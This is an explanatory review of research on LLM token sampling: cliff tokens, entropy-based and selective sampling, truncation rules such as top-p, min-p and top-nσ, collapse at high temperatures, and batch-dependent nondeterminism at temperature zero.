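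In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues took each wrong response with a cliff and drew new continuations from just before the first cliff token and from just after it. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 60% of attempts without the token and 23% with it. Given 64 attempts per problem, the models solved all of these problems at least once without the token, and 86% on average with it. Because the continuations were new, lucky or unlucky draws in the first experiment could not have caused the gap.

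The comparison is convincing because both conditions restart the response and differ in only one token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) is harder to interpret. It restarted a reasoning model's responses to exam questions at the 25th or 200th token and found that accuracy fell, especially at the 200th. It attributes the drop to the model's commitment to its original path. But continuing a model's own text with the same settings is ordinary sampling, which cannot lower accuracy on average. The drop must have another cause, such as different settings or restarting only selected responses.

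Ko and colleagues also recorded whether each cliff token was modal:

| Model | Non-modal share of all tokens | Non-modal share of cliff tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.7% | 25.0% |

In every model, non-modal tokens were far more likely than modal ones to be cliffs. They were about 22 times as likely in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as likely in Qwen3-8B. This is the most direct evidence that unlucky draws start failures.

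But in four of the seven models, most failures started with the most likely token, which greedy decoding would also have picked. That token's share of failures rose with model size in both families with several sizes. Nobody has tested much larger models this way, but if the trend continues in them, random draws would account for a shrinking share of wrong answers in mathematics.

Very unlikely tokens are rare in these data. Only six of the 709 cliffs were non-modal tokens at positions where the model was almost certain of another token, so that the drawn token had a probability of 1% or less. Such draws are scarce in a sample of 1,610 responses, and Ko and colleagues used the truncation rules that the models' developers recommend, which would have barred many of them. We therefore cannot tell from this study how dangerous a one-in-100,000 token is.

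### Which positions are risky

If a few positions cause most of the damage, software could decode greedily there and sample everywhere else. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, built such a system, which they call selective sampling. They define the sampling risk of a context x as

`risk(x) = R(x) - sum over v of p(v | x) × R(x + v)`

Here R is 1 if greedy decoding from that point on leads to the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the result of continuing greedily, and the second is the average result of sampling one token and then continuing greedily. If greedy decoding gives the right answer but tokens with a combined probability of 20% lead to a wrong one, the risk at that position is 0.2.

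To locate the risk, Troshin and colleagues took 100 correct greedy responses by Llama-3.1-8B to arithmetic problems and examined the positions where the modal token was a whole number. In one problem about buying sports gear, the model had to write the price of a pair of cleats. The modal token, "20", led to the correct total of 115, while the non-modal "30" led to an incorrect total of 105.

Some of these positions had a high risk under both top-p and min-p sampling. Truncation does not help much there because the wrong number is a fairly probable token.

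An obvious shortcut would be to look for positions with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates:

`H = - sum over v of p(v | x) × ln p(v | x)`

Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The risky positions in the arithmetic test tended to have high entropy, but a position can also have high entropy because there are several good ways to continue. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where a model's probability was divided between "company" and "company's". An entropy rule flags this as a fork, although the choice has no effect on the answer. Sampling continuations after each candidate token avoids this error but takes much more compute.

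Troshin and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. Its performance levelled off after about 500 training problems, and it adds little to the running time. They measured the trade-off between accuracy and variety as the area under a curve, where higher is better:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
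| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Min-p alone | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Temperature adjusted by entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A cruder version that switched to greedy decoding above an entropy threshold did no better than the entropy method in the table. Selective sampling beat min-p by a small margin at temperatures up to 0.5 and by a larger margin at higher temperatures.

These gains come from one model and from problems whose answers a program can check. Each new model needs its own classifier, and nobody could label the training data the same way for an essay or a conversation. Troshin and colleagues did not test whether the method affects harmful content.

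High-entropy positions can still be useful in training, where a rule for choosing tokens only has to be right on average. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The larger Qwen3 models improved at least as much as they did when trained on all tokens. The paper calls these high-entropy tokens "forking" tokens, but it selects them by entropy and does not test whether replacing each one would change the answer.

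### When the modal token is wrong

The arithmetic test used only responses that were correct under greedy decoding, so random draws could lower accuracy but not raise it. When greedy decoding leads to a wrong answer, R(x) is 0 and the sampling risk is zero or negative, because a random draw can't make the result worse.

In one of the forks that Bigelow and colleagues found, GPT-3.5 was answering a physics question and wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 metres per second squared, the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so greedy decoding gave 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth.

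In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) propose one reason why a model can wrongly favour common tokens. When the context gives the model little information, its predictions drift towards the overall frequency of each token in its training text, known as the unigram prior. This boosts commas and words like "and", whatever the subject. Liu and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's final layer encodes these frequencies, so they could weaken or strengthen the boost without changing the rest of the prediction.

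Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a maths problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then divided the cookies among the four friends, leaving out the host, and answered 18. The token "invited" had a probability of 16% but was less likely than the comma or "and". When they reduced the boost to 65% of its normal strength, "invited" became the most likely token, and the model counted the host and correctly answered 15. Without the adjustment, sampling at T = 1 would pick "invited" in 16% of runs that reached that point.

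Liu and colleagues describe these examples as illustrative trajectories, which do not show how often common words displace better ones. The intervention also changed the prediction at every position, not only after "friends".

The effect was smaller across whole benchmarks than in the example. Over 1,536 problems, the adjustment removed 14.3% of errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Changes of the same size in a random direction only lowered accuracy. However, the 65% strength was the best of several tried on the same problems, which biases the result upward. The best setting reduced errors somewhat on all nine models tested, from three families, but the reduction was statistically significant for only two.

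Rewording the question can also reveal wrong tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) compares the token in the original response with the token the model ranks first when given a paraphrase of the question. A large gap suggests the original token depended on the wording. Replacing tokens found this way improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones, so the benefit did not come merely from changing a failed response.

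### Snowballing and recovery

How much a bad token matters depends on what the model writes next. Bigelow and colleagues found a clear example of a growing error in a response to a HotpotQA question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Greedy decoding then produced "Mia" instead of "Robin", and almost every later continuation answered Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The response then placed her in a film she had not appeared in.

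*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues, had described this pattern, in which later text builds on an early false statement. Bigelow and colleagues cite the paper and contrast the pattern with a person telling a story who says "hole" when they mean "hotel". The person would normally correct the slip, but a language model might go on to tell a story about a hole.

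Models recover from some errors. In the cliff-token study, 32.4% of responses with at least one cliff token still ended in the right answer. In one Qwen3-4B response, the probability of success fell to 16% after two cliff tokens. It rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic.

Other experiments insert an error on purpose. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes a correct response with several reasoning steps, corrupts one step, cuts off the rest and lets the model continue. The model may silently ignore the error, correct it openly or carry it through to a wrong answer. Continuations that carry the error through repeat more of the inserted material than the others, which suggests that the error caused the wrong answer.

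*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. All of them corrected some inserted errors, including models whose developers had not advertised any training for self-correction. The errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. On one maths benchmark, two models without reasoning training, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, recovered about as well as the reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview.

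Early mistakes also affect reasoning models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave several open reasoning models a wrong first step as if they had written it themselves. Their accuracy typically fell by between 3.7% and 11.4%, and they wrote longer responses because recovering took extra work.

This benchmark has no results for the largest commercial models because their APIs generally don't let a tester insert text into the model's reasoning. The evidence on recovery therefore mostly concerns models older and smaller than the ones people now use.

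The inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, GPT-5 writes the errors that the tested models must overcome, such as 3 + 4 = 6. A token that was plausible to the model may be harder to spot. The cliff-token recovery rate avoids this problem, but it covers only mathematics.

Recovery requires both detecting an error and fixing it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied four open models and concluded that detection is the main obstacle. When the experimenters inserted a statement of low confidence into the reasoning, the models tended to move away from the wrong path, which suggests that an outside checker could help by marking doubtful steps. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was, so fixing errors is also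 a serious obstacle.

### Early tokens and safety

Bigelow and colleagues warn that a single token might also move a model into harmful language, and that a safety test could miss behaviour that only appears after that token. The opening of a response is an obvious concern, since a model that begins by agreeing to a request it would normally refuse has to reverse course to avoid harm. Their experiments included no harmful requests, though, so the rate of forks in exam questions cannot be used to estimate how often refusals fail.

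Training could reduce the danger either by making the bad token less likely or by making failure after it less likely. Ko and colleagues tried the first approach for mathematics. At each cliff, they trained the model to prefer a token that preserved its chance of success. Accuracy improved most when they used cliffs where the model had been uncertain. Training on cliff tokens with a probability above 99% barely worked, and lowered their average probability by at most 0.06 percentage points.

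The second approach is to train a model on examples in which something has already gone wrong. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) does this by randomly corrupting the model's internal state during training, so that the model has to detect and correct the damage to complete the task. A chatbot could similarly be trained on responses that open badly and then change course. This could reduce the number of harmful responses even if bad openings remained just as likely. Success with corrupted internal states does not establish that the approach would work for text, where the model also has to recognise that its own opening was a mistake.

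## Experiments that vary the temperature

Single-token experiments mostly leave out the least likely tokens because there are too many to test one by one. Raising the temperature makes all of these tokens more common at once, so an experimenter can measure their combined effect on accuracy and coherence, but can't tell which token caused a given failure.

### Why output can collapse suddenly

As noted earlier, unlikely tokens can together outweigh the modal token at high temperatures because there are so many of them. To see how abruptly this can happen, suppose that 50,000 tokens would be unsuitable at some point in a text, each with a margin of 16. Their total weight relative to the modal token is

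`W = N × exp(-m / T)`

where N is the number of unsuitable tokens and m is their margin. This gives 0.6% at T = 1, 23% at T = 1.3 and 117% at T = 1.5. A single close competitor with a margin of 1 changes far less, from 37% of the modal token's probability at T = 1 to 46% at T = 1.3. The same rise in temperature therefore makes a plausible alternative about a quarter more likely relative to the modal token, and the unsuitable tokens 40 times more likely.

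If every position in a 400-token response were like this, the response would contain about two unsuitable tokens at T = 1 and 74 at T = 1.3. A model may recover from two unsuitable tokens, but when almost one in five is unsuitable, it has little sensible text to build on. The unsuitable tokens may also make the model less certain of what comes next. If that reduced the margin from 16 to 14, the weight of the unsuitable tokens at T = 1.3 would rise from 23% to 105% of the weight of all other tokens.

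These unlikely tokens, usually called the tail, were the original reason for top-p. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable text produced writing that was bland, incoherent or stuck in loops. Sampling from the full vocabulary was not a good alternative, because the models' distributions had an "unreliable tail". They proposed top-p to remove the tail while keeping the randomness. In their tests, it was the best available method for generating long text that people rated highly and that was as varied as human writing.

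### Accuracy at different temperatures

La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, later tested truncation on questions with one right answer. Thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 50 school maths problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature (0.7, 1.0 and 1.3). Common defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is higher than most users would encounter.

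Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. La Rosa calls these models fragile. The other seven, which he calls robust, lost at most 10 points. The fragile models' results on MMLU-Pro were:

| Model | Correct, T = 0.7 | Correct, T = 1.0 | Correct, T = 1.3 | Hit length limit, T = 0.7 | Hit length limit, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
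| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 29% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from responses that never reached an answer. In the fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or had no answer the grading program could find rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. The share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. One Llama-3.1-8B response began by explaining an accounting method and ended in a string of unrelated words, including "sediment", "France" and "ordinances".

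A response can hit the length limit without being nonsense, as OLMo-3's 47% rate at T = 0.7 suggests. La Rosa therefore had another model label 152 responses without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Among the Llama-3.1-8B responses in the sample that hit the limit, all eight at T = 1.3 were incoherent, while all eight at T = 0.7 were sensible but too long. The sample did not include the other fragile models.

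For three of the fragile models, the accuracy of finished responses at T = 1.3 was within two points of greedy decoding on the same questions. For the other three it was lower, by 16 points in Hermes-3-8B, so temperature also caused some ordinary wrong answers. These comparisons rest on few responses. For example, only 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 responses finished in the required format.

The type of task affects how visible a collapse is. On GSM8K, the grading program takes the last number in a response as the answer, and nonsense usually contains a number. A tester who looked only at accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for bad arithmetic. The share of responses that hit the length limit is a better warning sign, and testers can measure it without knowing the right answers.

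The robust models also collapsed when La Rosa raised the temperature further. Gemma-3-12B lost 3 points on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3, 39 at T = 1.5 and 57 at T = 1.7. All three models in this test collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where responses are about half as long. Longer responses give unlikely tokens more chances to appear, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

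Nobody knows what determines the temperature at which a model collapses. Post-training plays some part, since Hermes-3-8B starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B and lost half as much on MMLU-Pro. Newer models can still be fragile, as Qwen3.5-9B was in the study, though Gemma-4-E4B, also released in 2026, was robust.

Each task had only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Hermes-3-8B, for example, lost 11 points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 in one run and none in a repeat. The MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, though Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed on a broader set. La Rosa turned off extended reasoning except in a small check, where Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on and about 3 with it off. The results may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

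### When truncation helps

La Rosa gave ten of the models four truncation rules. Three were top-p, top-k and min-p. The fourth, top-nσ, keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the largest logit. Temperature shrinks the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, was:

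| Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% | 7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 51% | 46% | 16% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 51% | 43% | 27% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 51% | 51% | 40% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 51% | 51% | 49% |

Every rule also improved the other fragile models' accuracy at T = 1.3. The best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. This recovery is larger than a user should expect, because La Rosa identified the best rule after seeing the results.

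No truncation rule clearly helped six robust models at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, and the data exclude gains above about 9 points with 95% confidence. The benefit of truncation in these tests was recovering accuracy lost to a high temperature, most of which a user can recover by lowering the temperature instead.

### Long texts and coding agents

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested much longer texts in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. They had ten open models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters write fiction, and disabled the end-of-text marker so that every text ran to 16,000 tokens. A judge model scored 1,500-token windows on a scale of 1 to 10.

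They tested two further rules. Top-H adds tokens in order of probability until the entropy of the kept set reaches a chosen fraction of the full distribution's entropy. P-less keeps tokens that are at least as probable as the event that two independent draws give the same token. The table shows the median number of tokens each rule kept per step and the scores of the first and last windows:

| Rule | Kept, T = 1 | Kept, T = 2 | First / last score, T = 1 | First / last score, T = 2 |
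|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 4.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 5.2 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 1.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 89,581 | 5.2 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Top-H, fraction 0.4 | 1 | 54 | 4.8 / 2.6 | 1.8 / 1.1 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 5.2 / 2.5 | 3.8 / 1.6 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 4.8 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 1.9 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 2.4 |

The choice of sampling rule made little difference at T = 1. At T = 2, only top-nσ maintained its scores, and top-p produced nonsense from the first window.

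The invented tail of 50,000 tokens shows why top-p fails so badly. Top-p with p = 0.9 excludes the tail as long as the modal token has at least 90% of the probability, which holds up to about T = 1.23. Above that, top-p has to add unsuitable tokens to reach 90%, and at T = 2 it admits about 45,000 of them. Min-p's limit on the margin rises only in proportion to T, so with a fraction of 0.1 it admits none of them until about T = 7. Min-p does worse in practice because real tails also contain tokens with smaller margins.

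Roush and colleagues describe the failure of long texts as an accumulation of small sampling errors. Each unsuitable token moves the text further from anything the model learned to continue, until the model can't recover. The clearest example is top-k at T = 1.5, which fell from 3.2 in the first window to 1.5 in the last. But accumulation does not explain the decline at T = 1, because greedy decoding, which never draws an unlikely token, fell from 4.8 to 2.5, about as much as the other methods. At that temperature, most of the truncation rules produced texts that ended in a repetitive loop at least 95% of the time.

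A further test by Roush and colleagues separates the effect of unlikely tokens from other effects of temperature. Software usually applies temperature before truncation. They reversed the order on four models, so that each truncation rule selected tokens at T = 1 and temperature only changed the odds among those tokens. Output quality then held up to T = 3 with min-p, Top-H and P-less, where the usual order produced nonsense. Top-p improved only partly and top-k hardly at all, because both already admit some unlikely tokens at T = 1. This is good evidence that unlikely tokens cause the collapse, since the temperature was just as high with both orders.

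Roush and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent, which types commands and edits files to fix real software problems. At T = 1 it solved 33% to 37% of 100 problems with every sampling rule. At T = 2 it solved none with top-p, top-k or Top-H, 16 with min-p, 50 with P-less and 51 with top-nσ. A stray character or broken quotation mark that a reader of fiction might overlook can make a command unreadable. At T = 1.5, agents using top-p averaged 6.6 malformed commands per attempt, and agents using top-nσ averaged 0.08.

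Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It solved about half of its problems under every rule at T = 1.5, and top-p still kept a median of one token per step in its long texts. Roush and colleagues suspect that the model's cap on its logits is the reason, but did not test this. No human checked the judge's scores for fiction, whereas the coding results come from software tests.

### The dispute over min-p

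Min-p has been the most publicly debated of these rules. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures, and also reported accuracy gains on GSM8K. According to La Rosa, those gains came from one model, Mistral-7B, at temperatures between 1.5 and 3.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, disputed min-p's advantage. According to La Rosa's summary, they searched the same number of settings for every rule and found that min-p's gains were indistinguishable from the other rules' gains. The number of settings must be equal because trying more of them produces a higher best score by luck alone. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores vary randomly, the best of the ten will on average beat the best of two by about one standard deviation.

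The later experiments support part of each side's case. In La Rosa's tests on robust models at ordinary temperatures, min-p did not clearly improve on plain sampling, and at T = 1 Roush and colleagues found little difference between truncation rules. At high temperatures, min-p has an advantage over top-p that uneven tuning does not explain. Roush and colleagues tried 22 settings of seven methods on eight models. By T = 1.6, every top-p setting scored below 1.5 out of 10, while min-p with a fraction of 0.3 still scored above 4 at T = 2.5.

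Nguyen, Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both that study and the original min-p paper. The study's results are not especially favorable to min-p, however, since top-nσ did better at T = 2. Min-p's advantage matters only if a user has a reason to choose such a high temperature. Someone who only wants correct answers can use a lower one.

### Good and bad tokens are mixed in the ranking

All the rules so far rank tokens by probability and cut the list at some point. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a theoretical reason why this can work. Suppose the model never gives a token less than exp(-δ) times its true probability, meaning its frequency in real text after the same words. Tokens that can really occur then have a combined probability of at least exp(-δ), which leaves at most

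`1 - exp(-δ)`

for a token that never occurs. A threshold at that level bars every such token. If the model underestimates no token by more than 5%, for example, a threshold of 5% is enough.

The guarantee does not ensure that good tokens are kept, and a threshold can remove many of them. If thirty words would fit equally well and each has a probability of about 3%, a threshold of 5% removes them all. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that if a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token without removing the good one too.

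Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, measured how often this happens. They took a partly written response, forced each of many candidate tokens into the next position, let the model finish greedily, and had a judge model score the result from 1 to 10. These are some of the tokens that Qwen3.5-35B could have written after "In" at the start of a story:

| Rank | Token | How the story then began | Score |
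|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | "In 2045, the last library" | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 508 | a Chinese word | a sentence mixing two languages | 5 |
| 35,007 | Darth | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

A cutoff low enough to keep Darth Vader also lets in both bad tokens, "Ineeded" and the less likely "Inebriated".

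Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a cutoff by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. Both multiply across the token choices in a response. Average precision has to be about 99.9% per choice for 95% of responses to stay valid through 50 choices. If a cutoff that precise removes 10% of the valid continuations each time, only 0.5% of all valid responses remain possible after 50 choices. They prove a general version of this result for any rule that cuts a ranked list, no matter how it chooses the cutoff.

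The proof assumes that every kept token is equally likely. In real sampling, a bad token at rank 208 is much less likely than the token at rank 1, so keeping it does less harm than it would under that assumption. The labels are also imperfect, because the judge model agreed with people about 81% of the time. A story opening also has far more valid continuations than a sum or a command.

Across the nine model sizes tested, larger models ranked valid tokens only modestly better. To measure how much variety is lost when valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, Banayeeanzade and colleagues let a model choose only among tokens already judged valid for its first two steps. The variety in meaning was then 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among settings that kept at least 80% of responses valid, the best scores were 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for both top-p and no truncation. These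 differences are small compared with the variation between tasks, but min-p did not beat top-k when each could use its best temperature, which is consistent with the position of min-p's critics.

Cutoffs can fail even when the model ranks tokens correctly. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens, those that begin a state's name, above the invalid ones. A cutoff set to the number of valid tokens would therefore have separated them perfectly, but the ordinary rules cut in the wrong place. The model also put most of the probability on a few states, and raising the temperature enough to even out the states gave too much probability to invalid tokens.

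### What truncation can and cannot remove

A strict rule can prevent collapse by leaving the model almost no choice. Top-nσ kept a median of one token per step in the long texts, and at T = 2 its output still ended in a loop 71% of the time. In a related test, Roush and colleagues always kept the second most probable token as well. On eight models at T = 2, this gave stories some variety and reduced loops from 75% to 2% with no loss of judged quality. The same change increased coding agents' malformed commands at T = 2 from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt, because the second-ranked token often broke a command that had to be exact.

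Finlayson and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by using more than a token's rank. A model computes its logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible distribution and gives some tokens too much probability. Their method uses the model's final layer to identify which tokens could owe their probability to this limitation. It can reject a probable token and keep a less probable one. In pilot tests on open-ended text, it outperformed ordinary thresholds only at settings close to greedy decoding. It also addresses only this one source of error.

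Many of the damaging tokens in the single-token experiments were plausible ones that no reasonable cutoff would remove. Truncation can even make such a token slightly more common. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, with the other 5% spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. Top-p with p = 0.95 and min-p with a fraction of 0.05 both remove those thousands of tokens and keep "Sure". Rescaling the remaining two probabilities then raises that of "Sure" from 5% to 5.3%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 without truncation would reduce it to about 0.3%. The repeated-prompt experiments discussed later address the effect on actual refusals.

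## Experiments at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but on real servers the same prompt often still gives different responses. This happens because the logits can differ slightly from one run to the next. The software always takes the token with the largest logit, so when two tokens are almost tied, a slight difference can change which one it takes.

### How rounding reverses a near-tie

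A logit is the sum of many products, and computers round as they add because floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer that keeps three digits has to store 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

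Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can store are 0.125 apart. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, use the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next token is almost equally likely to be "eggs" or "butter". Suppose (with invented numbers) that the logit of "eggs" is the sum of 20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the logit of "butter" is the sum of 20, 0.07 and -0.05. The margin is 0.08, less than one step of the format. If the computer rounds to the nearest step after each addition, the order decides the winner:

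| Order of addition | "eggs" | "butter" | Token taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 20.10 | 20.02 | eggs |
| First two numbers, then the third | 20.000 | 20.125 | butter |
| Last two numbers, then the first | 20.125 | 20.000 | eggs |

Adding 0.05 to 20 has no effect, because 20.05 is closer to 20 than to 20.125. If the computer adds the two 0.05s first, it gets 0.1, and 20.1 rounds up to 20.125. Real hardware usually keeps more digits during the addition and rounds to bf16 afterwards, so a single sum is more accurate than this. But rounding happens in every layer of the network, and the errors carry over from each layer to the next.

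### Why other people's requests matter

The programs that do arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels, can add up results in whatever order the GPU's many cores finish, but the kernels a model uses to generate text don't. Thinking Machines Lab tested the common explanation that the order varies because the cores finish at different times. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the result was exactly the same every time.

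The order of the additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core complete sums to compute. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds up the partial results. In another test by the lab, a row of numbers multiplied by a matrix gave one result on its own and a different one as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and each result was perfectly repeatable.

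As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is processed in. A server that received the same set of requests again would give the same outputs, but users control only their own requests, and the rest of the batch depends on traffic. An engineer who tries to reproduce a user's strange response on an idle server will run the prompt in a batch of one, and may never reproduce it.

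### A thousand runs of one prompt

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. Both birthplaces are correct, and the article does not report whether any version contained an error, so the test does not show how often greedy responses fail.

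The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This required changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. Attention is the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. An ordinary attention kernel may divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when it needs four cores, and into more or fewer parts when it needs more or fewer cores. The lab's version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

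Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% more than the standard time, though the lab had not put much effort into optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the lab's work, for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers.

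### From one flipped token to a different text

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, looked at how soon such a split happens and how far the texts then diverge. Their study is mainly about text classifiers, but it includes a small experiment in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote 128 tokens by greedy decoding. They ran each prompt once alone and once in a batch of 32, changing nothing else. They chose three prompts with a low, a medium and a high initial margin, and compared bf16 with fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits:

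| Initial margin | First different token in bf16 | Tokens that differed in bf16 | First different token in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 14 | 91 of 128 | none |
| 0.579 | 4 | 119 of 128 | none |
| 2.200 | 9 | 116 of 128 | none |

Repeated runs with the same batch size were identical, so the change of batch size caused the differences. The prompt with the smallest initial margin diverged last, so the initial margin does not predict when a text will diverge. From the point of divergence onwards, roughly 80% to 97% of tokens differed. These counts can overstate the change in meaning, because an extra word in one version shifts all its later tokens by one position.

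Three hand-picked prompts and one small, old model can't show how common this divergence is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar check on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but with a single prompt, so it too shows only that divergence can happen. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the response first differed at token 58 from the one produced when the prompt ran alone. In batches of 32 and 128 it matched, so a larger batch does not necessarily make a difference more likely.

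The results for classifiers look very different. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of 226,104 classifications. In bf16, it changed some labels, mostly where the two leading classes had close scores. It changed 31% of labels where the gap between those scores was below 0.01, and 0.2% where the gap was 0.25 or more.

Kasa and colleagues explain the contrast with a version of the margin argument. If rounding moves every logit by at most ε, the leading option can lose at most ε and a competitor can gain at most ε. The choice therefore cannot change if

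`margin > 2 × ε`

A classifier makes one choice, usually with a wide margin, but a model that writes text makes hundreds, and the text is certain to stay the same only if every choice has a wide enough margin. Suppose 1% of choices are near-ties and a new batch size reverses a tenth of those. A single classification would change once in 1,000 times, while a 1,000-token response would change somewhere 63% of the time. After the first change, the two runs have different contexts, so even tokens with wide margins can differ.

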